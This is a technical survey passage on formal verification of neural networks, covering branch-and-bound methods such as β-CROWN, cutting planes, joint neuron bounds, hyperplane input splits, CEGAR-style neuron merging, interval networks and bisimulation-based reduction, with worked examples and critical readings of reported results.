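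The largest of the four bounds is 2, which is exact. A verifier can prove y ≤ 2 with three cases instead of four if it splits on s first. When s ≤ 0, y = ReLU(t) ≤ ½t + 1 ≤ 2, so that case needs no further split. When s ≥ 0, the bound s + ½t + 1 still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the verifier also splits on t, which completes the proof.

In larger networks, the saving depends on which neurons the verifier splits first. Shmuel and Katz describe one heuristic that quickly estimates the output bound each possible split would give, then picks the split with the best estimate. With bad choices or hard verification questions, the number of cases still grows exponentially.

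A verifier also has to use the conditions that define each case. In the case s ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0, y equals 2x₁. If the verifier minimises 2x₁ over the whole input box, it gets −2, at inputs where the two conditions do not both hold. This bound is looser than DeepPoly's lower bound of 0 before any split. A linear program could include the conditions, but solving one for every case is slow.

β-CROWN builds the conditions into bound propagation. Wherever s ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0, subtracting β₁s + β₂t from y can only lower it, for any non-negative numbers β₁ and β₂. The minimum of y − β₁s − β₂t over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound on y within the case. With β₁ = β₂ = 1 the expression is 0 everywhere, so the bound rises from −2 to 0. The method tunes these numbers by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does with slopes. All of this runs on a GPU, which can process many cases in parallel.

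Bounds can also shrink the set of inputs that a verifier still has to consider. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) does this during branch and bound, using linear constraints from bound propagation to clip the input region and tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. In the example, suppose we want to prove that y stays below 2.5. DeepPoly has already shown that y ≤ x₁ + 2, so any counterexample must have x₁ ≥ 0.5. On that smaller range, both totals lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2. Their upper lines become 0.8s + 0.4 and 0.8t + 0.4, so y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which proves the property without splitting on any neuron.

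Verifiers combine these techniques in different ways. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver, along with bounds from α-CROWN. PyRAT splits the input ranges on small problems and the ReLUs on larger ones. CORA, a zonotope-based verifier, splits both inputs and neurons, and repeatedly tightens a set that encloses all the unsafe inputs. These methods are now well enough known that a team at Stony Brook University built a verifier in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The verifier combines slope tuning, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and GPU-based branch and bound, and came second in the 2026 competition.

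### Cutting planes

A mixed-integer program describes a ReLU network exactly by giving each unstable neuron an extra variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Call these variables p and q for the two neurons in the example. Since neither ReLU can output more than 2, the program includes the inequalities

ReLU(s) ≤ 2p
ReLU(t) ≤ 2q

and others that make the output equal the total when the neuron is active. If a solver lets p and q take fractions, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program and the triangles return. The false maximum of 3 occurs at p = q = ¾, with each neuron three-quarters active.

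A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that excludes some of these fractional points but no real solutions. Integer programming has used cuts for decades, but bound propagation could not include them in general form. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* introduces GCP-CROWN, which accepts any linear inequality on the network's variables, including p and q, and keeps the speed of bound propagation on a GPU.

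GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a general mixed-integer solver. Such solvers scale poorly, so large networks get no benefit. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces BICCOS, a method that derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself.

In the example, solving one case helps with the others. Suppose again that the aim is to prove that y stays below 2.5, and that the search has just shown that y is at most 2 when both neurons are active. Any counterexample must then have at least one inactive neuron, so it satisfies p + q ≤ 1. With this cut, the two inequalities above give y ≤ 2(p + q) ≤ 2, so the other cases contain no counterexample either. The cut does not hold for every input, since both neurons are active at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but it is sound because it excludes only inputs that the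 search has already verified.

### Bounding several neurons together

A joint bound limits a combination of several neurons' outputs and can therefore pass the barrier. In the example, the two upper lines add up to

ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) ≤ ½s + ½t + 2

The triangles allow both neurons to be at their worst at the same time, but the inputs do not. To find out how much smaller the constant can be, take the difference ReLU(s) − ½s + ReLU(t) − ½t in each of the four cases. It equals x₁ if both neurons are active, −x₁ if neither is, and x₂ or −x₂ if only one is. None of these exceeds 1, so

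ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) ≤ ½s + ½t + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2

The joint bound is exact. The verifier analyzes the cases once, while constructing the inequality, and does not create separate subproblems for the rest of the network.

The earlier verifiers kPoly and PRIMA compute joint bounds for small groups of ReLUs throughout the network. Both approximate the smallest convex region that contains each group's possible inputs and outputs. Shmuel and Katz object that this takes a lot of computation on large networks, and propose computing joint bounds for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose these neurons with a modified branching heuristic, reasoning that the neurons worth splitting are those whose individual bounds are too loose.

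Their method combines at least two of the chosen neurons at a time, with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. This gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why they choose no more than three. As in the calculation above, the method works out the constant for every pattern of active and inactive neurons and keeps the loosest. A linear-programming step then uses the new inequalities to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. In their worked example, DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, so it narrowly fails to prove that the output is never negative. Adding eight joint bounds raises the lower limit to 0.1.

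They added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier that normally uses DeepPoly's bounds, and applied it only once per question, before any splitting. They tested it on 344 robustness questions about small, fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per question. Most of the networks use LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant. The table shows how many questions Marabou settled with DeepPoly alone, with joint bounds for a few neurons, and with joint bounds for nearly all of them.

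| Network | Questions | DeepPoly alone | Joint bounds, few neurons | Joint bounds, nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5x100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8x100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14x28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

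The total number of answers rose by 49%, but 65 of the 99 additional answers come from the 8x100 network alone. (The text of the paper gives DeepPoly 156 answers on the first four networks, but the rows add up to 174, which also fits the 49%.) On the network with products and softmax, joint bounds for nearly all neurons settled every question but took an average of 6,485 seconds each. The selective method averaged 54 seconds on the 29 questions it settled. It therefore gives up some precision, but the time saved usually outweighs the loss.

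Shmuel and Katz also report that the average time fell by 17%. This figure is hard to interpret because each average covers only the questions that its method settled. Many easy questions took longer with joint bounds because DeepPoly alone was enough to settle them. Shmuel and Katz themselves wrote the version with joint bounds for nearly all neurons. The experiments include neither PRIMA nor α,β-CROWN, so they show an improvement to Marabou but not how it ranks among current verifiers.

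Even joint bounds are limited in precision if they treat each layer separately. Take an input x between −1 and 1, and let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). The next layer computes a − ReLU(a − b), which is the smaller of a and b and is always 0, because one of the two is always 0. The possible pairs (a, b) form two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The smallest convex region that contains them is a triangle, which includes the point (½, ½), where the output would be ½. No convex description of the first layer can therefore give an upper bound below ½, even if it covers all the layer's neurons jointly. Bounding both layers jointly or splitting the input range at x = 0 would avoid this problem.

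### Splitting along hyperplanes

Verifiers for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, often split the input box instead of the neurons. They cut one input's range in half, bound the output on each half and repeat. This is simple, but cuts parallel to the axes may leave the same neuron unstable after every split.

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) illustrates the problem using a network that computes the larger of two inputs, x and y, as x + ReLU(y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 1. Halving the range of x n times towards 1, while y keeps its full range, gives an upper bound of (2ⁿ + 2)/(2ⁿ + 1) for the piece next to 1. This is 1.33 after one split and about 1.001 after ten, and it never reaches 1. Proving a slightly weaker property, such as an output below 1.01, would take only a few splits, so the method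 fails only because the limit to be proved is exactly the network's maximum output.

Their tool, DCut, instead cuts along the line y = x, where the neuron switches between active and inactive. It describes the inputs with two new coordinates, one proportional to y − x and the other to y + x. The first is positive on one side of the cut and negative on the other, so the neuron is stable on each side. Hjort and Rezine call these coordinates a basis in the usual sense of linear algebra, which is unrelated to basis neurons, the neurons kept in a reduced network.

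The change of coordinates is a linear map, so DCut can add it as an extra layer in front of the network and run ordinary bound propagation. On the active side, this propagation shows that the neuron is stable but still gives an output bound of 1.5, because a box in the new coordinates covers points outside the original square. DCut then repeats the analysis in the old coordinates, treating the neuron as active, and the output simplifies to y, which is at most 1. The inactive side works the same way, so one split completes the proof.

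In deeper layers, a neuron's total is not a linear function of the inputs, and bound propagation gives only linear lower and upper bounds on it. DCut therefore creates up to three subproblems. In one, the lower bound is at least 0, so the neuron is active. In another, the upper bound is at most 0, so the neuron is inactive. The third covers the remaining inputs, where the neuron may stay unstable. Each cut needs a linear-programming solver, but only for the inputs and the cuts made so far, not the whole network. The procedure is sound if its bounds and cuts are sound, but Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that it terminates.

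On ACAS Xu, DCut needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, an older verifier that cuts one input at a time. Each DCut split requires more computation because it involves linear programs and repeated analysis, so the number of splits overstates the gain in speed. ReluVal is a suitable baseline for isolating the effect of the cuts, but the comparison does not show how DCut would perform against β-CROWN, which also forces neurons into chosen states and does not need to change the input coordinates.

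An extra input layer can also tighten bounds without splitting. In the study of wireless image transmission, an error in estimating the channel rotates all the transmitted symbols by the same unknown angle. Separate intervals for each symbol would let every symbol rotate differently, so the verifier represents the rotation with two numbers and a linear layer that applies them to all the symbols. This lowered the median bound on the reconstruction error from 0.46 to 0.27 for the largest decoder. With an angle error of up to 10 degrees and a decoder trained to be less sensitive to noise, the method certified 192 cases, while separate intervals certified 19.

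### Beyond ReLU networks

Language models such as GPT-2 are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply softmax, which turns scores into proportions. GenBaB, part of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to such functions, but the models' size remains an obstacle.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes to check whether GPT-2 keeps predicting the same next token under small changes to its input representation. The model has 124 million parameters and chooses among 50,257 tokens. The method estimates how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs, then enlarges the estimate by a safety factor chosen from experiments. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at a radius of 0.002. A factor of 2 eliminated the unsound results in the 450 cases tested on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but lowered the certified share to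 40%. Unlike DeepPoly's bounds, these certificates are not proofs, because the factor rests on tests and an untested input could still violate one.

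## Merging neurons by their effect on the output, with refinement

DeepPoly and the methods that tighten it analyze the original network. Elboher and colleagues instead verify a smaller network whose output is never below the original's, and restore some of the lost detail if the proof fails.

### One output and one limit

The method only handles requirements that a single output y not exceed a limit c, so a requirement on several outputs must first be converted to that form by adding a few neurons. Suppose a network's score for label 2, y₂, must never exceed y₁ or y₃, the scores for labels 1 and 3. Two new neurons compute ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and a new output z adds them up. Since z is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₃, the requirement becomes z ≤ 0. Local robustness works the same way, with one extra neuron for each wrong label.

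### Sorting neurons by their effect

Ensuring that a change to the network can only raise the output requires knowing how each neuron affects it. Raising a hidden neuron's value often raises the output along one path and lowers it along another, so the method replaces such a neuron with several copies. Each copy keeps all the incoming weights, so it computes the same value as the original, but it keeps only some of the outgoing weights. Together the copies pass on exactly what the original neuron did, so the network's output stays the same.

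The sorting starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. For example, a neuron might have three outgoing connections. Those with weights 2 and −1 lead to neurons that raise the output, and the one with weight 4 leads to a neuron that lowers it. Increasing the first neuron's value raises the output through the connection with weight 2 and lowers it through the other two. Elboher and colleagues separate connections by both the sign of the weight and the effect, so they replace this neuron with three copies. A neuron can need up to four copies, so the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network can become 1,200 before any merging begins.

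### Merging two neurons

Two neurons in the same layer can be merged if their outgoing weights have the same sign and they affect the output in the same direction. If they raise the output, the merged neuron has the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection and the larger bias. If they lower it, the merged neuron has the smaller weight on each connection and the smaller bias. In both cases, each outgoing weight of the merged neuron is the sum of the two original weights.

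The following example comes, with one neuron left out, from Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)
b = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2)
y = 2a + b

Both neurons raise the output. The larger weights are 4 and −1, the larger bias is 2, and the outgoing weights add up to 3, so the merged network is

m = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2)
y′ = 3m

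At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the original outputs 5 and the merged network outputs 15. To see that y′ is never below y, compare the totals before ReLU. The total of m exceeds that of a by 3x₁ + 1 and that of b by 2x₂. Neither difference can be negative, and ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so m ≥ a and m ≥ b. Therefore

y′ = 2m + m ≥ 2a + b = y

The same argument works for any number of inputs. In a deeper network, the merged neuron raises the values of neurons that raise the output and lowers the values of those that lower it, so the final output still cannot decrease.

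The proof requires x₁ and x₂ to be nonnegative. ReLU outputs always are, but the first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which may be negative. Elboher and colleagues state the inequality for every input, but it fails on their tiny network from the first section, ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(−x). The rule merges its two hidden neurons into 3ReLU(x), which outputs 0 at x = −3, while the original outputs 6. Measuring each input from the bottom of its range repairs the rule. For x between −1 and 1, substituting x = t − 1 keeps t from being negative. The two neurons become ReLU(t − 1) and ReLU(1 − t), and the merged output is 3ReLU(t + 1), or 3x + 6. This is above the original throughout the range, though by a wide margin.

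Merging can continue until each hidden layer has at most four neurons, one for each combination of sign and effect. An ACAS Xu network would then have at most 24 hidden neurons.

### The refinement loop

In the example, the original output never exceeds 10, which it reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The merged output reaches 18 at the same point. What happens next depends on the limit:

- If the limit is 20, the verifier proves that the merged network respects it, and the proof transfers to the original at once.
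- If the limit is 9, the verifier may return the input (1, 0). Running the original on it gives 10, so the counterexample is real and the property is false.
- If the limit is 12, the verifier may return the same input, but the original's output of 10 is allowed. The counterexample is spurious, and the method splits a merged neuron and verifies the new network.

This procedure is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), and researchers had used it on other kinds of systems since 2000. Each split restores some of the original network, so after finitely many rounds either the verifier gives an answer or no merged neurons remain. The loop is therefore sound and complete if the verifier is.

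The method also uses the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split off. It scores each original neuron once per incoming weight, multiplying the change in that weight by the gap between the neuron's value on the counterexample and the merged neuron's value. Suppose three neurons have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), so the merged neuron has (4, −1). On the input (1, 0), the originals output 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron outputs 4. The highest score is 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third. The method therefore splits off the first neuron and leaves the other two merged.

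Elboher and colleagues tried two ways to build the first reduced network. The first method merges neurons as far as possible. The second merges the most similar pair at each step and stops when the reduced network violates the property on one of a set of sample inputs. The first method was almost always faster, although they had expected the second to do better. The first method needed more rounds of refinement, but each round was easy.

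### Results on ACAS Xu

The experiments compared the loop with plain Marabou, which the loop calls, with a limit of 20 hours per question. The first set of questions checks two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The second checks robustness around 20 points per network at r = 0.1. The median runtimes cover only the questions both versions solved and count only the time spent in Marabou.

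| Questions | Total | Solved by Marabou | Solved with merging | Median, Marabou | Median, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two properties | 90 | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| Robustness | 900 | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Merging clearly helped on the first set. On the second, it was much faster on most questions but failed on 88 more than plain Marabou. The robustness questions were also fairly easy by design, because Elboher and colleagues chose points where one piece of advice scored far better than the rest, and checked only whether the second-best advice could overtake it. A very coarse network is often enough for that, but when it isn't, refinement can take more time than merging saves. Trying the merged network for a few seconds before switching to plain Marabou would probably have beaten either method alone.

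Network size explains only part of the gain. On the robustness questions, the network that finally gave the answer had 104 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original (including inputs and outputs). On the first set it had 385, so it was larger than the original and still easier to verify. The paper's explanation is that many of the original neurons were still merged.

### NARv: fewer copies and a second way to remove neurons

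Liu and colleagues built NARv, a tool that changes three parts of the method. First, it separates connections by their effect on the output and ignores the sign of the weight. The neuron with outgoing weights 2, −1 and 4 then needs two copies instead of three, and the network at most doubles in size. The merging proof still holds because it requires only that raising a neuron's value moves the output in a known direction.

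Second, NARv can freeze a neuron, replacing it with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound if the neuron raises the output, and its lower bound otherwise. The next layer's biases absorb the constant, so the neuron can be removed. In the example, a never exceeds 2, and freezing it gives the output 4 + b, which is at most 10, the true maximum. Merging also left one hidden neuron but gave 18, because the incoming weights are so different. NARv finds the neuron with the smallest typical value, estimates how much precision each option would lose, and chooses the one that would lose less.

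The third change is to the order of refinement. Suppose x is not negative and feeds two neurons with weight 1 each. Both feed the same two neurons in the next layer, the first with weights 3 and 1 and the second with weights 1 and 2, and the output is the sum of those last two neurons. This network computes 7x. Merging the first layer and then the second gives 8x, but merging them in the opposite order gives 10x. Elboher and colleagues assume that the grouping of neurons alone determines the reduced network, which is true within a layer but not across neighbouring layers. Undoing the steps in an arbitrary order can therefore produce a network that is no longer an over-approximation. NARv records the dependencies between steps and reverses a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

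Liu and colleagues tested NARv on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and on a 6x100 CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of ten hours per question. With Marabou as the verifier, NARv solved 95 of 100 MNIST questions and 34 of 48 CIFAR-10 questions, while Marabou alone solved 69 and 16. With an older verifier, Planet, NARv raised the number of CIFAR-10 questions solved from 1 to 21. NARv helped more on harder questions. At the smallest MNIST radius, the verifier solved every question with or without NARv, but took longer with it, 100 seconds on average compared with 60.

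They also ran the 2020 method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness questions per radius, with one hour for each. The table shows how many questions each method solved.

| Radius r | NARv | 2020 method, stopping at a sample violation | 2020 method, merging fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 |

NARv's final networks had between 210 and 271 hidden neurons on average, depending on the radius, compared with 300 in the original network. The 2020 method's final networks had between 684 and 887.

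These results are hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which full merging was the better strategy. There, it solved 805 of 900 questions at the larger radius of 0.1 and ended with about 104 neurons. The shorter time limit can explain only a little of the difference, because half of the 805 questions took under 0.03 seconds. The choice of input points may explain more, since the 2020 experiments used points where one output was a clear favourite. NARv performs much better on the questions Liu and colleagues used, but the size of its advantage probably depends heavily on those questions.

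### Carrying results over and raising the limit

Each round of the loop normally starts from scratch, although the new network differs from the last by only a few splits. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) reuses what the verifier has already ruled out. Suppose the verifier has shown that no violation is possible while the merged neuron m is active. After m is split into a and b, no violation is possible with both active, because the same input would make m active and give the merged network an output at least as high. So once the verifier has fixed a as active, it can set b to inactive without checking the case where both are active. The inequalities would also support the stronger rule that any violation must have both a and b inactive, since m is active whenever either of them is.

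The rule applies only where the verifier has made matching case splits in the two searches. It also requires changes inside the verifier, while the original loop works with any verifier that returns counterexamples. On 1,080 ACAS Xu questions with a two-hour limit, the rule cut timeouts from 125 to 102 and the number of search states by 21.5%. The extra bookkeeping took almost a tenth of the running time.

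Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, try to prevent spurious counterexamples by raising the limit on the merged network's output. If merging adds at least d to the output on every input in the set, then proving that the merged output stays below c + d also proves that the original output stays below c. In their example, x lies between 20 and 21, and merging turns the output 3ReLU(10x) + 4ReLU(x) into 7ReLU(10x). The original output lies between 680 and 714, and the merged output between 1,400 and 1,470. With a limit of 800, every input is a spurious counterexample. But merging adds at least 1,400 − 714 = 686, so the limit can rise to 1,486, and the merged output stays below that.

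With this change, the method finished 2,674 questions on ACAS Xu and three MNIST networks, compared with 1,618 for the 2020 method, though on one of the MNIST networks it finished fewer (529 against 595). But the gain may have little to do with merging. Cohen and colleagues compute d as L − U, where L is a lower bound on the merged output and U is an upper bound on the original output. If the merged network stays within the raised limit, its output is at least L and at most c + L − U, so U ≤ c. In that case, U alone already proved the property, without the reduced network. In the example, the upper bound of 714 was already below the limit of 800.

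The experiments fit this explanation. With interval bounds, the new method finished 397 ACAS Xu questions, the same number as the 2020 method. It finished 833 with DeepPoly and 851 with another, faster kind of bound propagation. The comparison does not include bound propagation alone on the original network, which would have shown whether the explanation is right. Raising the limit is still a sound idea, and a better estimate of d could make it useful. In the example, bounding the difference between the two networks on the same input gives 70x − 34x = 36x, which is at least 720.

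### Convolutional networks

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) remove connections instead of merging neurons. They choose a layer deep in the convolutional part of the network, compute bounds for its neurons and cut all the connections leading into them. Each of these neurons becomes an input that can take any value within its bounds. They also remove earlier neurons that no longer lead to the output. Refinement restores the connections of selected neurons.

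This loses the relation between neurons. Suppose a network computes x in two places and outputs the difference, which is always 0. If x is between −1 and 1, replacing one of the two copies with a free input over the same range lets the output range from −2 to 2. This is enough to prove that the output stays below 5, but not that it stays below 1. The method does not need to sort neurons or reduce the property to one output, because the free inputs include every combination of values that the real neurons can take.

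On 900 robustness questions about three MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons, the method solved 13% more than plain Marabou within an hour. On the questions that both solved, it took 16% less time on average. Nearly all of the benefit came from properties that hold, including 61 on which Marabou alone ran out of time. When a real counterexample existed, the method often had to restore the whole network before finding it.

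Ostrovsky and colleagues also compared five rules for choosing which neurons to restore first, with a random order as a control, and found that the choice made little difference. They conclude that gradual refinement does not work well here. Most verification questions either can be answered with a very small network or require almost all of the original.

The refinement loop can also run on the full network. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies it to branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose, the relaxed problem yields a spurious counterexample, and the method looks for the neurons whose relaxation caused it. In the earlier example with y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both neurons contribute to the false maximum of 3, so both are candidates for splitting. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, choosing neurons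 this way led to smaller search trees and shorter running times than established baselines.

### A separate network for each property

Merging neurons by their effect on the output makes the reduced network specific to the property being verified. A neuron that raises one label's score may lower another's, so a network reduced for the first label gives no valid bound for the second. The reduced network also bounds the output only from above. The method therefore cannot produce a single small network to inspect or to check against many requirements.

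The method's guarantee requires a single output and a single direction of error that counts as safe. Merging neurons loses information, and the method stays sound by making every resulting error fall in that direction. If raising a neuron's value raised one relevant output and lowered another, neither the larger nor the smaller weight would be safe for both.

The restriction is also weaker than it first appears, because the inequality y′ ≥ y does not involve the limit and holds for every input set on which the incoming values are nonnegative. MNIST pixels are never negative, so one reduced network for the question "does any other digit outscore 3?" could serve for every image of a 3 and every radius, and ten such networks would cover all the digits. Refining a network for one image would still leave it usable for the others, since the refined network is still an over-approximation everywhere.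 When NARv and the convolutional method replace neurons with bounds, the resulting networks cannot be reused this way, because those bounds hold only for the given input set.

More recent work mostly builds a separate reduced network for each question. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons to find which input features are enough to determine a network's answer, even if the other features change by up to a given radius. It builds the reduced network for one input, one radius and one candidate set of features. If the set is sufficient for the reduced network, it is sufficient for the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the network for a given input set, and outlines how an independent program could check the resulting proof.

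## Merging neurons by their weights: interval networks and bisimulation

A merged neuron with fixed weights can safely bound the neurons it replaces from above or from below, but not both. Interval neural networks instead give each weight of a merged neuron a range, so one reduced network bounds every output from above and below. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Afzal, 2020) introduced them for ReLU networks.

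### Weights that are intervals

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, illustrate the construction with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons and three outputs:

a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(−x)
y₁ = a + b, y₂ = a, y₃ = b

Suppose a and b merge into one neuron, h. Their incoming weights are 1 and −1, so h has the incoming weight [−1, 1]. Each outgoing weight is the smallest interval that contains the two original weights, multiplied by 2 because h replaces two neurons. For y₁ both original weights are 1, which gives [2, 2]. For y₂ and y₃ they are 1 and 0, which gives [0, 2].

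The multiplication is necessary because h replaces two neurons. Prabhakar and Afzal give an example in which the original network outputs 2 for the input 1. Without the multiplication, intervals that cover the original weights give only the output 1.

For a given input, the reduced network's output is the set of all results it can produce as each weight varies over its interval. At x = 1, the original network outputs (1, 1, 0). The reduced network gives the same result with an incoming weight of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0. Other weights in the intervals give values of y₁ anywhere between 0 and 2.

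A correct choice exists for every input because h can always equal the average of a and b. The average lies between the two values, and ReLU is continuous, so some total between the two original totals produces it. The incoming intervals allow that total. If the original outgoing weights to some neuron are v and w, that neuron should receive

va + wb = 2 × (va + wb)/(a + b) × (a + b)/2

The last factor is the value of h. The fraction in the middle is a weighted average of v and w, so it lies between them, and twice the fraction lies in the outgoing interval. (If a and b are both 0, any weight will do.)

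Most verifiers are designed for fixed weights, so Prabhakar and Afzal translate the interval network into a mixed-integer program and solve it to find the output range. The program stays linear because ReLU outputs are never negative, so a neuron with value z and an outgoing weight between l and u contributes between lz and uz.

### Conditions on the activation function

The argument uses two properties of ReLU. Its outputs are never negative, which makes the fraction a proper weighted average, and any average of its outputs is also its output for some total between the ones that produced them. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the construction is sound for every activation function with both properties. They also prove that if a function takes both positive and negative values, or lacks the second property, the construction fails for some network that uses it.

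Leaky ReLU has the first problem. If it halves negative totals, the example network outputs (0.5, 1, −0.5) at x = 1. In the reduced network, y₂ and y₃ are both h times a weight between 0 and 2, so they cannot have opposite signs. The second problem is rarer, because every continuous function produces the required averages. It does affect a threshold function that passes on totals of at least 1 and replaces the rest with 0. At x = 1 the correct y₁ is 1, but h can only be 0 or 1, so y₁ = 2h is either 0 or 2.

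Sotoudeh and Thakur handle negative values by adding a constant. If a neuron's output is never below −c, adding c makes it non-negative, and one extra neuron per layer lets the next layer subtract c again. For tanh, c = 1 works for every input. Leaky ReLU has no lowest value, so c has to come from bounds over a limited input region, and the guarantee holds only in that region.

The shift also reduces precision. For the Leaky ReLU network with x between −1 and 1, c is 0.5. At x = 0, the original y₂ is 0. The shifted h is 0.5 and its outgoing weight lies between 0 and 2, so after subtracting 0.5, y₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

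### Octagons and polyhedra

Separate intervals can't express relations between weights. In the example, the outgoing weights of h should be (2, 2, 0) when a is active and (2, 0, 2) when b is, so the last two add up to 2. Sotoudeh and Thakur allow other descriptions of the set of weights, including polyhedra and octagons. An octagon can limit the sum or difference of any two weights. If it requires the last two weights to add up to 2, the reduced network keeps the relation y₁ = y₂ + y₃. With intervals, the network can output (2, 0, 0), which violates this relation.

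The description must include the values between the original weights. A list of only 1 and −1 for the incoming weight would be more compact but would exclude the 0.5 needed at x = 1. For convex descriptions such as intervals, octagons and polyhedra, it is enough to compute a finite number of combinations and take the smallest description that covers them. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not test how much precision the richer descriptions add or how much computation they require, and they leave open which neurons to merge.

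### Why the output ranges become so wide

Interval weights lose the cancellation between merged neurons, even when those neurons are exact duplicates. Suppose two neurons always output the same value z, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other, so it receives 0. After merging, the outgoing weight is twice the interval from −1 to 1, so the same neuron can receive anything from −2z to 2z.

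Each layer then multiplies these ranges by new interval weights. The tiny network from the first section, ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(−x), becomes a single neuron with incoming weight [−1, 1] and outgoing weight [2, 4]. For inputs between −1 and 1, its output range is 0 to 4, while plain interval arithmetic on the original network gives 0 to 3.

INNAbstract (Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues, 2023) is a merging method based on interval networks. It also covers tanh, which most reduction methods do not. According to Ladner and Althoff, it can reduce the ACAS Xu networks from 300 hidden neurons to a total of 10 neurons, but the resulting output sets have a radius of up to 10¹⁷, which is too large to prove any useful requirement.

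A rough calculation makes the number less surprising. Merging all 50 neurons of an ACAS Xu layer into one multiplies the outgoing weights by 50. Over six hidden layers, this alone gives a factor of 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. The original network also sums 50 contributions per neuron, but these have different signs and largely cancel, whereas in the reduced network they can all take the same extreme value.

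### Bisimulation

If two neurons always have the same value, one can replace both exactly, without intervals. Its new outgoing weights are the sums of the two neurons' outgoing weights, so in the subtraction example the combined weight is 1 − 1 = 0.

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) extends this idea to whole networks. The term "bisimulation" comes from the theory of computing processes, where two states are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other. A bisimulation of a neural network groups the neurons in each layer so that all neurons in a group have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

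The individual weights may differ. Suppose u and v are in one group, so they have equal values, and the next layer contains

s = ReLU(u + 3v)
t = ReLU(2u + 2v)

Both neurons receive a total weight of 4 from the group, so both equal ReLU(4u) and can merge. Working forward through the layers in this way gives a reduced network that computes exactly the same function as the original, provided that each input has its own group.

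Prabhakar's algorithm starts with each layer's neurons in one group and separates those with different biases or activation functions. It then keeps splitting any group whose members receive different total weights from some group in the previous layer. When no such group remains, the result is the smallest network this kind of merging can produce. The published pseudocode also puts all the inputs in one group, which is a mistake for most uses. It would merge ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with ReLU(x₂ − x₁), since both have a total incoming weight of 0, and the result would be correct only when x₁ = x₂. Starting with each input in its own group avoids this.

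Exact matches are rare in trained networks, and the definition misses some redundancy. It never merges ReLU(x) with ReLU(2x), although the second is always twice the first.

### Allowing small differences

A δ-bisimulation lets the biases and total incoming weights within a group differ by up to δ. The merged neuron takes its weights and bias from members of the group, so the result depends on which members are chosen. There may be no single best grouping. In Prabhakar's example with δ = 0.2, a neuron with incoming weight 1.0 can merge with either of two others, one of which has weight 0.8, but all three cannot merge because those two differ by more than 0.2.

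The reduced network no longer computes the same function, so Prabhakar bounds the error. With k layers after the input, the bound on each output is

b((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1), where a = λnw and b = λ(pLm + 1)δ

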